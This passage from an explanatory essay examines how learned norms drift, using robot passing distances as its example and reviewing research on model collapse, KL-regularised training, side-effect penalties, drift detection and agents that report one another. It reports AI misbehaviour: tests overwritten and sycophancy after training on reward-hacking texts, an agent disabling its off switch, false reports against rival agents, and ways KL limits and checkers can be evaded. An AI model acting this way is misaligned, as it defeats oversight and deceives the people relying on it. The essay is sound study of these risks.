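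Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't usually delete old data when new data arrive. In a simple regression model, they proved that error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last. If each generation adds to the data instead, the *i*th contributes 1/*i*² as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error. The language models and image generators they tested also avoided collapse when data accumulated.

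Since then, the dispute has moved to how realistic each assumption is. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that, in a regression setting, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that researchers were using eight different definitions of collapse, and that several of the worst predictions depend on unrealistic conditions. Meanwhile, developers deliberately train on synthetic data. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that it made up about 40% of the training mix for Phi-4, a capable small model. Microsoft selected and filtered that data, so Phi-4's success is weak evidence about the effects of careless reuse.

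All this work concerns statistical fidelity, or how well a model reproduces the original data, so it is only an analogy for norm erosion. A model that learned perfectly from the twenty-fifth robot's passes would lose no fidelity but still pass people at 50 cm.

Accumulating data also works less well against a push than against random error. The contributions of pushes shrink as 1/*i* rather than 1/*i*², so their total grows without limit. This is why the robot that averaged every pass on record never settled.

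Loss of fidelity might still contribute to erosion. Most records of conduct contain little disapproval, so repeated training could lose the complaints before the conduct itself. This is a conjecture, and the collapse experiments didn't measure it.

Self-training can weaken a model's caution even when nothing harmful appears in the data. Shao and colleagues tested models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them, and the models' safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. The customer-service agent didn't show this steady decline, which looks more like forgetting than like copying a predecessor's bad conduct.

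### Text about how AI behaves

A model may also learn behaviour from descriptions of what AI systems do. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers wrote synthetic documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to exploit flaws in its training rewards but contained no demonstrations of it. A model trained further on these documents became more sycophantic and sometimes tried to overwrite the tests in coding tasks. Later training removed the most severe behaviour, but subtler effects remained.

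Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the effect from the start of training in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on ordinary text mixed with different amounts of writing about AI. More text about misaligned AI produced more misaligned answers. More text about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and some of the difference survived later training. These models are small by current standards and were tested with questions about described situations, so it is less certain how much the text would change what a large model does as an agent.

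Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an early version that sometimes imitated transcripts from the company's research on AI deception. Anthropic had published the transcripts, and they ended up in the training data.

A model can pick up another model's behaviour from text that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. A developer who read the numbers would have found nothing about owls to remove. Traits passed this way only when both models had the same or a closely matched starting point, a condition that successive versions of a product might meet.

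These studies show that training text can pass a disposition from one model to another, but not that ordinary records of agents' small violations have shifted the norms of a released model. Developers filter their data and train models further before release, and either step could weaken or reverse the effect.

### People who adapt to machines

An agent that learns only from people can still pick up a norm that other agents shifted, if people change their behaviour after dealing with those agents. In the mixed robot town, people stopped the drift when they held to 100 cm and let it continue when they adapted to the robots. It therefore matters whether real people would hold to their norm or adapt.

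Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, had 29 people discuss a children's charity with five chatbots that encouraged donating. Participants could give up to $5 of their payment. When the chatbots resembled them in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, the average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04. With dissimilar chatbots, it rose only from $0.16 to $0.38, which could be chance. Participants with similar chatbots also reported stronger norms in favour of giving than those with dissimilar ones. One participant said, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

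The study consisted of a single session. Every participant talked to chatbots, so the study can't show what half an hour of thinking about charity would have done by itself. The chatbots also argued for donating, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their arguments from the effect of their example.

Larger experiments suggest that such effects can carry over to how people treat each other. Gu, Chen and colleagues call this "norm leakage" and review the evidence in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. In experiments by Tey and colleagues, 1,261 participants worked with the same model, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI made more demanding requests and later judged an unrelated person's work slightly more harshly. In a study of 4,171 people by Harrell and Traeger, playing economic games with uncooperative bots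 reduced later cooperation with humans.

Zhang and colleagues found that unfair treatment by an AI made people less willing to punish unrelated human wrongdoers. This matters for drift because a norm is easier to shift when fewer people object to violations. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most of these effects are short-term and that it is unknown how large they remain over time.

People may also become stricter when they know a machine is learning from them. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment at Washington University in which players could reject an unfair split of money at their own expense. They did so more often when they thought their choices would train an AI, and they continued to do so after the AI was gone. If pedestrians knew robots treated their silence as consent, they might complain more.

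Driving studies come closer to the robots' case because following distance, like passing distance, can shrink a little at a time. Magali Gouy and colleagues (2014) had people drive in a simulator beside lines of automated trucks. The trucks kept gaps of either 0.3 or 1.4 seconds, about 8 or 39 metres at 100 km/h. When the trucks were closely spaced, drivers followed the car in front more closely and spent more time less than a second behind it. The effect didn't carry over when the spacing changed, so drivers seem to have been responding to the trucks around them at the time.

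Eva-Maria Skottke and colleagues (2014) did find that people who had themselves ridden in the automated convoy at short gaps left shorter gaps when they took over the driving. Neither study followed people for months on real roads or trained new vehicles on what the drivers did. Together they support one step of the loop, in which machines influence how people drive.

### A human violation built into a fleet

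A company can also build a common human violation into thousands of machines at once. Many American drivers roll slowly through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop. From October 2020, test versions of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance software could do the same at up to 5.6 mph. The software did this only at junctions where every approach had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and only when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

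Many careful drivers would recognise these conditions, and Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. But unlike the shuttle reviewers, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, did not accept a clean record as a reason to relax the written rule. After meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update.

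Tesla's engineers chose to have the cars roll through stop signs, so the cars didn't infer this norm themselves. But the software setting repeated the violation wherever the cars went, far beyond the one junction where a human driver doing the same would set an example. Tesla used the same central control to withdraw the behaviour from every car with one update, which no authority could do with human drivers.

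In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles for faults that again included entering junctions with stop signs without stopping completely. Later versions of the software learned much of their driving from video of human drivers. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, more than 95% of drivers creep through stop signs. A system that copied them would break the law at nearly every stop sign, unless its engineers selected examples from the few drivers who stop.

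## How can slow drift be detected and limited?

Federal regulators could object to Tesla's rolling stops because the law still required a full stop, regardless of what most drivers did. Agents that learn a norm from observed behavior often have no written rule to compare it with. Detecting drift in the limit they learn therefore requires a record of where that limit started and a way to distinguish a slow decline from ordinary variation.

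### Adding up small shortfalls

Suppose the limit in a robot town starts at 100 cm and falls by 0.5 cm a generation. An inspector takes one reading per generation, which typically misses the true distance by about 5 cm (the standard error).

Comparing each generation with the one before can't distinguish the fall from chance variation. Both readings contain error, so their difference has a standard error of about 7 cm, fourteen times the half-centimetre fall the inspector is looking for. For that fall to equal three standard errors, a common alarm threshold, the inspector would need about 1,800 readings from every generation.

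Comparing a reading with the original 100 cm works better, because the fall accumulates while the error stays about the same size. After 30 generations the limit has fallen by 15 cm, which is three standard errors. But by then pedestrians have lost those 15 cm, and the inspector has not used the 29 earlier readings, most of which were also low.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses all the readings. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection, and JMP's software guide *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends it for gradual drift.

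1. Subtract the new reading from 100 cm and divide by 5, which gives the shortfall in standard errors.
2. Subtract an allowance of 0.5, so that trivial shortfalls don't build up.
3. Add the result to a running total, and set the total to zero if it has become negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold of 5.

If *z*ₙ is the shortfall in generation *n* and *C*ₙ the running total, then

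*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − 0.5)

Without noise, the shortfall grows by 0.1 standard errors each generation. The first five generations add nothing, the sixth adds 0.1, the seventh 0.2, and so on.

| Generation | Fall in the limit (cm) | Shortfall (standard errors) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 7 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm in generation 15, after half the loss that the single comparison needed. In practice, noise makes this advantage smaller. An inspector who checks every new reading against 100 cm has a better than even chance of an alarm by generation 19, because eventually random error adds to the drift and makes a reading low enough. Noise also makes the cumulative sum's alarm earlier, but by less.

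Any such test sometimes raises an alarm when nothing has changed. SAS, another maker of statistical software, describes the usual measure, the average run length, which is the average number of samples taken before an alarm. It should be long when the process is on target and short once the process has shifted. For these settings, David Siegmund's standard approximation gives an average of about 940 generations between false alarms. The three-standard-error rule gives about 740, so the earlier warning doesn't come with extra false alarms. But an operator who monitored 1,000 norms this way would still get roughly one false alarm per generation and would have to pay somebody to investigate it.

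The allowance determines which shifts the test catches fastest. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting it to half the shift that matters most, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. SigmaXL, whose software uses 0.5 and 5 as defaults, mentions advice to use a larger allowance such as 0.9. In the robot town, an allowance of 0.9 would cut false alarms to about one in 40,000 generations and delay the real alarm to generation 19.

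If the limit falls by no more than 2.5 cm in total, the allowance absorbs the shortfall and it never accumulates. More seriously, the test depends on the inspector keeping the original reference. If the inspector replaces 100 cm with each generation's limit, the true shortfall is 0.1 standard errors every time, which is less than the allowance. Whether the alarm sounded would then depend very little on how far the limit had fallen. A council that charted only distance would also miss robots that began passing people faster. The alarm would sound in the second town too, even though residents there had agreed to 80 cm.

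### What counts as a change

An agent's designers can also build the comparison into its reward, so that it loses something by changing the world. They then have to choose a reference, just as the inspector does. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, examined three choices. They wanted to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room, without having to list every possible side effect. Their agent receives

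task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

where β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Measuring from this baseline captures the full change since then, however gradual, but it also penalizes the agent for what others do. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent could reach its goal without touching a dish on a conveyor belt. Under this baseline, with either of the two penalties that measured how many options a change destroyed, it took the dish off the belt because a customer would otherwise have eaten it, which can't be undone. A delivery robot with this baseline might similarly get in the way of people who had decided to walk closer together.

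The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. In a separate test, some versions also led the agent to disable its off switch, which it never did under the starting-state baseline.

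The stepwise-inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for a change only when it makes it, so it has no reason to undo its good work later. Agents using this baseline behaved well in the sushi and vase tests. But every comparison starts from a world the agent has already altered. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole when the comparison is made, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by simulating what would follow from each action, which requires a good model of the world.

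Krakovna and colleagues tested single agents on small grids, with no norms to learn, but the choice of baseline has a clear parallel in the robot town. A robot with a stepwise baseline would be penalised for its own 2 cm but not for the 40 cm that earlier robots had taken. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, as the robots' risk of a complaint did, and the baseline moves with each generation, then each generation's first centimetre brings only a small penalty.

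Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for judging an agent's effects. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a car on a winding road, where an agent that did nothing would crash. Compared with that outcome, the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee while driving, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, a robot working among others that pass pedestrians at 60 cm would get no penalty for passing that close, because without it the pedestrian would have met one of the others.

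*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concluded that an impact regularizer's baseline, deviation measure and penalty strength are all hard to choose in practice, and that the best methods of the time left fundamental problems unaddressed. It still considered the approach promising.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models use a penalty of this kind when they train a model by reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of

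reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its possible responses have moved from those of a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage of training. It is zero when the two agree completely. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain that the reward is more trustworthy while the model stays near its starting point, because the reward only approximates what people want and is usually built from the early model's outputs.

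This protection slows learning, and Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent developers have dropped the penalty for tasks that a fixed rule can grade. Others keep the penalty but update the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty increasingly dominates as training goes on, so the model changes less and less. It therefore replaces the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same so that the reference can follow progress "without allowing a single large drift". Many small drifts are still possible with this method.

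Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a formula for how far resets can take a model. Suppose training finds the best model for the objective in each round. It then multiplies the probability of every response by e^(*ηr*) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here *r* is the response's reward and *η* is 1/β. If the reference moves to the new model after each round, then after *t* rounds

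new probability ∝ original probability × e^(*tηr*)

A single round with a penalty *t* times weaker would give the same result. Every reset renews the allowance.

For example, suppose a robot's original model passes too close 1% of the time. A close pass earns a reward of 1 because it is quick, other passes earn 0, and *η* is 1. With a fixed reference, the share of close passes settles at 2.7%, however long training continues. With resets, it reaches 60% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten, although the penalty is equally strong in every round.

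Huang and colleagues make a good case for resetting the reference. They constructed a problem in which the original model would find a best answer within about six attempts on average. But when they trained it using a basic method with a fixed reference, the number of steps needed grew exponentially with the accuracy they required. The average reward rose at first, but the best answer became so rare that the model almost stopped receiving the signal it needed to learn. Simplified versions of common methods avoided this when they reset the reference. The theory assumes that the best answer is whatever earns the most reward, and that assumption fails for a robot whose reward omits the pedestrian.

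There is also evidence that moving the reference can make models better by other standards. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this with methods that train directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. On a summarisation task, a moving reference raised the rate at which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's output by 8.4% to 15%, depending on the method. At the same distance from the original model, the versions with a moving reference also scored higher on qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Gorbatovski and colleagues write that moving away from the original isn't bad in itself, and that they deliberately relaxed the limit on it. Ackermann and colleagues also found that resets led to models on which the reward was more accurate, so a moving reference may sometimes reduce the exploitation of a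 faulty reward.

None of these tests followed a small unwanted habit through many rounds to see whether it grew. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the reference is updated. In one version, Gorbatovski and colleagues blended the current model into the reference at every training step and got the best results when the current model had a weight of 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.6, the original model's direct weight in the reference falls below 1% after six steps. By contrast, the robots' limit settled with a weight of only 0.1 on the original norm, because that weight never shrank.

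A fixed reference is not a complete safeguard either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that when the reference only predicts what a trusted agent would do, a KL limit may not reliably control an advanced agent. The argument is theoretical, since present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model gave it some support. Part of the difficulty is that the KL penalty can be small even for actions the reference considers unlikely. An agent that always takes an action to which the reference gave a probability of 1% incurs a penalty of only ln 100, or about 4.6, times β. If the reference learned from robots that passed too close half the time, the penalty for always passing too close is ln 2, or about 0.7, times β.

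### Capping the total

Designers can let a reference move but limit its total movement. An operator might let each generation's limit differ from the last by up to 2 cm, but require the council's approval before it falls below 90 cm. The robots could then follow small changes in how people walk, and the drift would stop after five generations.

The cap has to apply to the distance from the original model, not to the sum of the steps, because the steps can add up to much less than the total change. In the robot example, no round moves the model by a KL of more than 0.13 from that round's reference, and the five rounds add up to 0.31. But the KL between the final model and the original is 2.09, so a monitor that summed the rounds would report less than a sixth of the change. Passing distances don't have this problem, because two changes of 2 cm in the same direction add up to 4 cm.

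A cap can stop changes that people want. The residents who agreed to 80 cm would have to get the council to act before their robots could pass at that distance. Boundary-pushing agents will also go as far as the cap permits, so in practice the council would be choosing 90 cm as the new norm. The largest remaining weakness is the people who can lift the cap. If they grant another 10 cm each time the robots reach the cap without an accident, they will repeat, in larger steps, what the shuttle reviewers did with eroded O-rings.

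### Lines that stand out

People who expect to be tempted often choose a line in advance. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012) explains why this can work with a story in which Gandhi is offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and the offer is repeated. The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, but the man who decides about the sixth is only 95% as pacifist as the original and doesn't mind going down to 90%. If every Gandhi accepts a successor who is 5% more murderous, he ends up killing everyone in sight.

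Alexander suggested that Gandhi commit beforehand to stopping at 95%, for example by giving a friend his most valuable possessions to destroy if he took a sixth pill. The line works best if it is a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. For example, someone playing a computer game late at night can resolve to stop at midnight. When midnight comes, ten more minutes will always seem worth it, but playing on means giving up the only line that stood out, and probably playing until morning. A resolution to stop at 12:10 would be harder to keep, since 12:20 would be just as good.

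Unlike Gandhi, the robots never change their goal, only their estimate of the limit. But in both cases each step seems negligible on its own. A robot considers only the next 2 cm, while the total change is what affects pedestrians. A limit of one metre is easier for people to remember than 87 cm, and a sensor can check it.

A commitment needs somebody outside to enforce it, like Gandhi's friend, because a round-number limit won't restrain a robot that can revise its own rule. Bright lines are also crude. A strict one-metre rule would stop a robot on a pavement too narrow for it, even if everyone there was happy to let it by, and robots that obey the rule may speed up instead. A line can survive some exceptions. Alexander pointed out that several European countries ban Holocaust denial without having gone on to ban other unpopular opinions, presumably because tradition has made the exception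 a Schelling point of its own. An exception for narrow pavements might hold in the same way, but one for robots that are running late probably wouldn't, as most robots could claim to be late.

### Choosing whose conduct counts

If agents' own conduct moves the limit, designers can try excluding it from the reference pool so that agents learn only from people. This is easy on a pavement, where a camera can tell a robot from a courier. It is much harder online, because much text and code has no reliable label showing whether a person or a model wrote it.

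An imperfect filter can still help. In the mixed town, removing nine in ten robot passes would work as well as complaints about nine in ten did. It would almost completely protect a learner that uses the mean, but not one that looks for the closest unpunished pass.

Filtering also discards evidence. People can't show a robot how to behave in situations that only robots face, such as two of them approaching the same pedestrian from opposite sides. And human conduct isn't always a good model; most drivers, for example, don't come to a complete stop at stop signs.

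Learning only from people can still fail to prevent drift, because people adapt to the robots. Suppose people start passing one another at whatever distance the robots leave. The next robots learn only from people, infer the previous robots' distance, and pass 2 cm closer. The limit then falls by the full 2 cm every generation, even though the training data includes only passes made by people. Using only records from before the robots arrived would prevent this, but those records would miss any later change that people had good reasons for.

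### Learning from complaints

A learner that takes account of disapproval can notice that people dislike what they put up with, but it has to treat silence as weak evidence of approval. Suppose a robot passes pedestrians at a fixed distance, and they complain about 5% of passes if they dislike that distance and 1% if they don't mind it. Each complaint then multiplies the odds that they dislike the distance by 5, while each silent pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so one complaint offsets about 39 silent passes. If people do dislike the distance, 100 passes will typically bring five complaints and 95 silences, which together multiply the odds by about 62. The robot can therefore learn that people dislike the distance even though they don't complain about 95% of the passes.

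The robot needs accurate values for those rates, though, and the rates can change. If people grow tired of complaining and object to only 1% of the passes they dislike, 100 disliked passes will typically bring one complaint. A robot that still assumes 5% will then cut its estimated odds that people dislike the passes to about a twelfth. Complaints also come more often from people who have the time and confidence to make them. A council can correct for both problems by asking a sample of residents how close is too close. But surveys cost money, and a resident who arrived last year may answer 60 cm because that is the only distance they have known.

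Other agents can also object to violations. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents worked well until an automatic checker had accepted the violation, and much less well afterwards. A designer who relies on such objections therefore needs agents to raise them before a checker accepts the violation, and must also consider why an agent might object.

### When agents report one another

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested what happens when language-model agents can report one another for breaking written norms. It used three simulated settings: marketing agents competing for the votes of social media users, chatbots competing to give the answer that users preferred, and fishing companies sharing a lake whose fish stock could collapse. The norms came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising rules and a United Nations code for fisheries. Each simulation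 ran for 15 rounds, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing more.

Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Some had explicit instructions to win at all costs, and some of those also had hints or orders to misuse the reports. The others had no such instructions, but Ye and Steinhardt had trained them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They broke the norms far more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code.

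The simplest system removed any agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents that had been trained on unrelated data filed many false reports, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. An agent lost nothing by filing a report, nobody checked it, and it eliminated a competitor whether or not the competitor had done anything wrong. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent reported mostly accurately, since a rival's overfishing did deplete the reporting agent's stock. The agents that Ye and Steinhardt instructed to win aggressively did file false reports there, and most of the companies were gone within three rounds.

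Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other systems. One had a small language model check each report before acting on it. Another also removed the reporter if the check failed. The other two tracked each agent's reliability and weighted its reports accordingly. The table shows how well each system separated bad agents from good when the bad ones came from the unrelated training. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

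| Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the reporter if it was false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weight reports, with growing penalties for false ones | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Checking did better than the simplest system in all 12 combinations of setting and bad actor. Removing false reporters worked best against agents instructed to abuse the system, because they reported so often that they soon got themselves removed. But removal punished honest mistakes as harshly as abuse, and it did worse than chance against the chatbots in the table.

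The weighted systems start every agent with a reliability of 2/3. After *v* valid reports and *f* false ones, the simpler version gives it

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*)

If true and false reports count equally, an agent can exploit this by mixing them. After ten of each, its reliability is still 0.52. The other version counts the first false report *k* times as much as a true one, the second 2*k* times, the third 3*k* times, and so on. With *k* at 3, the same agent's reliability is 0.07. The system checks an accused agent only when the combined weight of the reports against it reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough, but it would take ten from agents with a reliability of 0.07. This version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. In eight of the 12, it also needed less checking than the system that checked every report, though in another it needed 71% more.

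These systems are relevant to whether agents can safely treat disapproval as evidence, but they don't test whether a learned norm would hold, because they punish violations of a norm that the designers wrote down. A delivery company could file false complaints about a competitor's robots until the robots kept an unnecessarily wide distance and the competitor lost customers, or its own robots could endorse one another's close passes. Weighting complaints by the complainant's record would make both tactics harder, but somebody would have to establish which complaints were true, and Ye and Steinhardt note that a sophisticated adversary might attack the checking model itself.

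The checker compared conduct with a fixed text. A checker that instead learned what is acceptable from the agents' recent conduct would reject a correct complaint about a 60 cm pass once most robots passed at that distance. Each rejection would then lower the reliability assigned to pedestrians who still remembered the 100 cm norm.

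## When is a changing norm an improvement rather than erosion?

A limit fixed at 100 cm would protect pedestrians who still want that distance, but it would also overrule the residents of the second town, who agreed to 80 cm. A fixed reference resists good changes as well as bad ones, so designers need a way to tell them apart.

### Why some norms should change

On 1 February 1960, four Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a Woolworth's lunch counter that served only white customers, and stayed when the staff refused to serve them. Other protesters joined them, sit-ins spread to other cities, and the store began serving Black customers at the counter that July. An agent that had learned its norms from decades of conduct there would have classed the students' act as a violation, and an anchor to those norms would have made it accept segregation for longer.

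The sit-in also exposes a weakness in defining norm erosion by what the people a norm protects would have rejected at the start. Many white customers would have rejected integrated counters, so if they were the people the norm protected, ending segregation counts as erosion. The definition only makes sense for norms that protect something people have a fair claim to, and no record of conduct or complaints can settle whether a claim is fair. The definition also leaves out anyone the norm burdens. For example, a robot that swings a metre wide of one pedestrian may block a wheelchair user coming the other way.

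Norms can also outlast the circumstances that justified them. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, give the example of a vaccination requirement that no longer applies once a pandemic is over. They note that disobedience may be desirable even in a system that works well. Other norms are based on a mistake from the beginning. If people first kept 100 cm from robots because they wrongly believed the machines couldn't brake faster, learning that they can is a good reason to come closer.

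The students in Greensboro and the robots in the first town both broke a norm, but the students wanted everyone to notice and risked arrest to make their case. A robot that passes at 98 cm gives no reasons for doing so, and hardly anyone could notice it.

### What silence can hide

The robots treated the absence of complaints as approval, but a pedestrian may keep quiet for other reasons. She may not have noticed that the distance shrank, may not know whom to tell, or may have given up after earlier complaints. Compliance is similarly ambiguous. Ajmeri and colleagues point out that existing measures don't distinguish people who follow a norm because they believe in it from those who follow it because they fear punishment.

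She may also think that everybody else is happy with the robots. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group systematically misjudge what their peers think. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, stresses that the members must share the error, so one person's mistake isn't enough.

Four classic studies found pluralistic ignorance about alcohol among college students. Researchers compared students' own attitudes with their estimates of other students' attitudes. Students believed they were more uncomfortable with drinking on campus than the average student, which can't be true of students in general. They made the same mistake about their friends. A student who disliked the drinking might therefore keep quiet because she thought she was the only one, and her silence would help convince others who disliked it that they were alone too.

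One of the four studies followed students over a semester. The men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed the norm to be, while the women's didn't change. So a false belief that others approve can turn into real approval, at least in some people. A council that surveys pedestrians late enough may find sincere acceptance that began as a false belief about what others accept.

The misunderstanding can be corrected. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had some new students discuss pluralistic ignorance about drinking, while others discussed how individuals make decisions about it. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less, though students who had learned that their peers dislike heavy drinking might understate how much they drink. Still, a council could try something similar by publishing what residents privately think of the robots.

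A shared error also makes the absence of complaints weaker evidence. With the complaint rates used earlier, 100 silent passes cut the odds that people dislike the distance to about a sixtieth, if each silence is independent evidence. If all 100 pedestrians kept quiet because they had seen others keep quiet, their silences together might be little more evidence than a single silence, which lowers the odds by about 4%.

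### When one step makes the next more likely

Someone who opposes a 90 cm rule because it will lead to 50 cm is making a slippery-slope argument. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), defended a modest version of this argument, which people often dismiss as a fallacy. He counted as a slippery slope any case in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about B, which you oppose. The argument depends on whether later voters, legislators and judges are likely to draw a line between A and B, not on whether somebody can draw a sensible one.

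Volokh used the claim that gun registration leads to confiscation to distinguish six ways this could happen. The last column of the table applies them to an invented council considering a 90 cm rule.

| What the first step does | From gun registration to confiscation | From 90 cm to 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Changes attitudes | People come to see owning a gun as a privilege | People assume that experts found 90 cm safe |
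| Escapes attention | Busy voters ignore one small change after another | Nobody attends a meeting about 10 cm |
| Builds momentum | Supporters of gun control look stronger to legislators | Delivery companies look stronger to councillors |
| Shifts power | Fewer people own guns, so fewer vote to keep them | People who dislike robots walk elsewhere, so fewer complain |
| Lowers the cost | The government knows which homes to search | Robots already carry the sensors they need for close passes |
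| Triggers another rule | The register gives police legal grounds for a search | Robots with a 90 cm limit qualify for narrower streets |

Volokh found only the last two fairly plausible for guns. He also noted that a first step can make the second less likely, for instance by energising its opponents.

The change in attitudes needn't be irrational. Somebody who knows nothing about peyote may reasonably infer from Congress's ban that it is dangerous. Volokh called this the is-ought heuristic, and expected it to matter most where people have no strong views, trust the lawmakers and find the question complicated. The heuristic has limits, though. Americans' expectations of privacy in their phones rose only briefly after the Supreme Court ruled in favour of privacy.

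A first step can also change which options look extreme. Volokh described an experiment in which people chose the better deal from two cameras, and half picked the mid-level model over the cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive third camera, people preferred the mid-level model to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, 80 cm sounds drastic when the choices are 100, 90 and 80. Once the council has adopted 90, the choices may become 90, 80 and 70, which makes 80 look like the compromise.

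Volokh thought slippery slope warnings that give no mechanism deserved their bad reputation, because listeners will ask why a slope should appear here when it hasn't elsewhere. The robot towns show why he was right to demand a mechanism. Equally small steps took the limit to zero in the all-robot town but barely moved it in the mixed one, so nobody could have predicted either result just from knowing that each step was small. They would also have needed to know how much of each step the next learner inherited.

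The robots all apply the same rule to the latest passing distance, so if the rule produces one step, it will probably produce the rest. The same isn't true of a chain of separate decisions. If each of ten decisions has a 90% chance of following the one before, the chance of completing all ten is only 35%, so it is a fallacy to treat the last as almost certain just because each one is plausible.

Supporters of a change can commit the opposite fallacy of assuming that the total must be harmless because each step is. Volokh quotes Aristotle, who compared such steps to small expenses that eventually use up a fortune. Others argue that people who can stop now will also be able to stop later. Volokh replies that they may still be able to stop but no longer want to.

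Historical examples rarely settle these arguments, because it is hard to show that the first step caused the second. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh recalls that a health official in Princeton denied in 1993 that restricting minors' access to cigarette machines was a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. Her commission later banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. Attitudes to smoking were changing across the country, so the ban might have come anyway. Many people also think it was an improvement. Volokh wrote that when experience changes people's minds, some call it learning and others call it desensitisation.

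### Testing a change in the two towns

Robots in both towns now pass at 80 cm. In the first, pedestrians have merely stopped complaining. In the second, residents have come to prefer this distance, partly because robots that swing out a full metre get in other people's way. Five questions can help tell these cases apart, though none is decisive alone.

One test is whether the people affected know the earlier standard. Residents of the second town do, so they can compare the two distances. Most pedestrians in the first town don't, so their silence isn't evidence that they accept the change.

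The council should also ask whether people endorse the whole change from 100 cm to 80 cm, because a pedestrian who doesn't mind going from 82 cm to 80 cm might still object strongly to it. A questionnaire that also offers 60 cm could make 80 cm look moderate, through the same effect as in the camera experiment.

One sign of improvement is that someone argued for the change openly. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Mario Rizzo and Douglas Glen Whitman point out that actions in law, ethics and policy usually need a justification. Residents of the second town argued that the robots were slow and predictable. Their opponents could dispute that reason, and it wouldn't apply to a faster model. Nobody in the first town gave a reason, so there was nothing to dispute.

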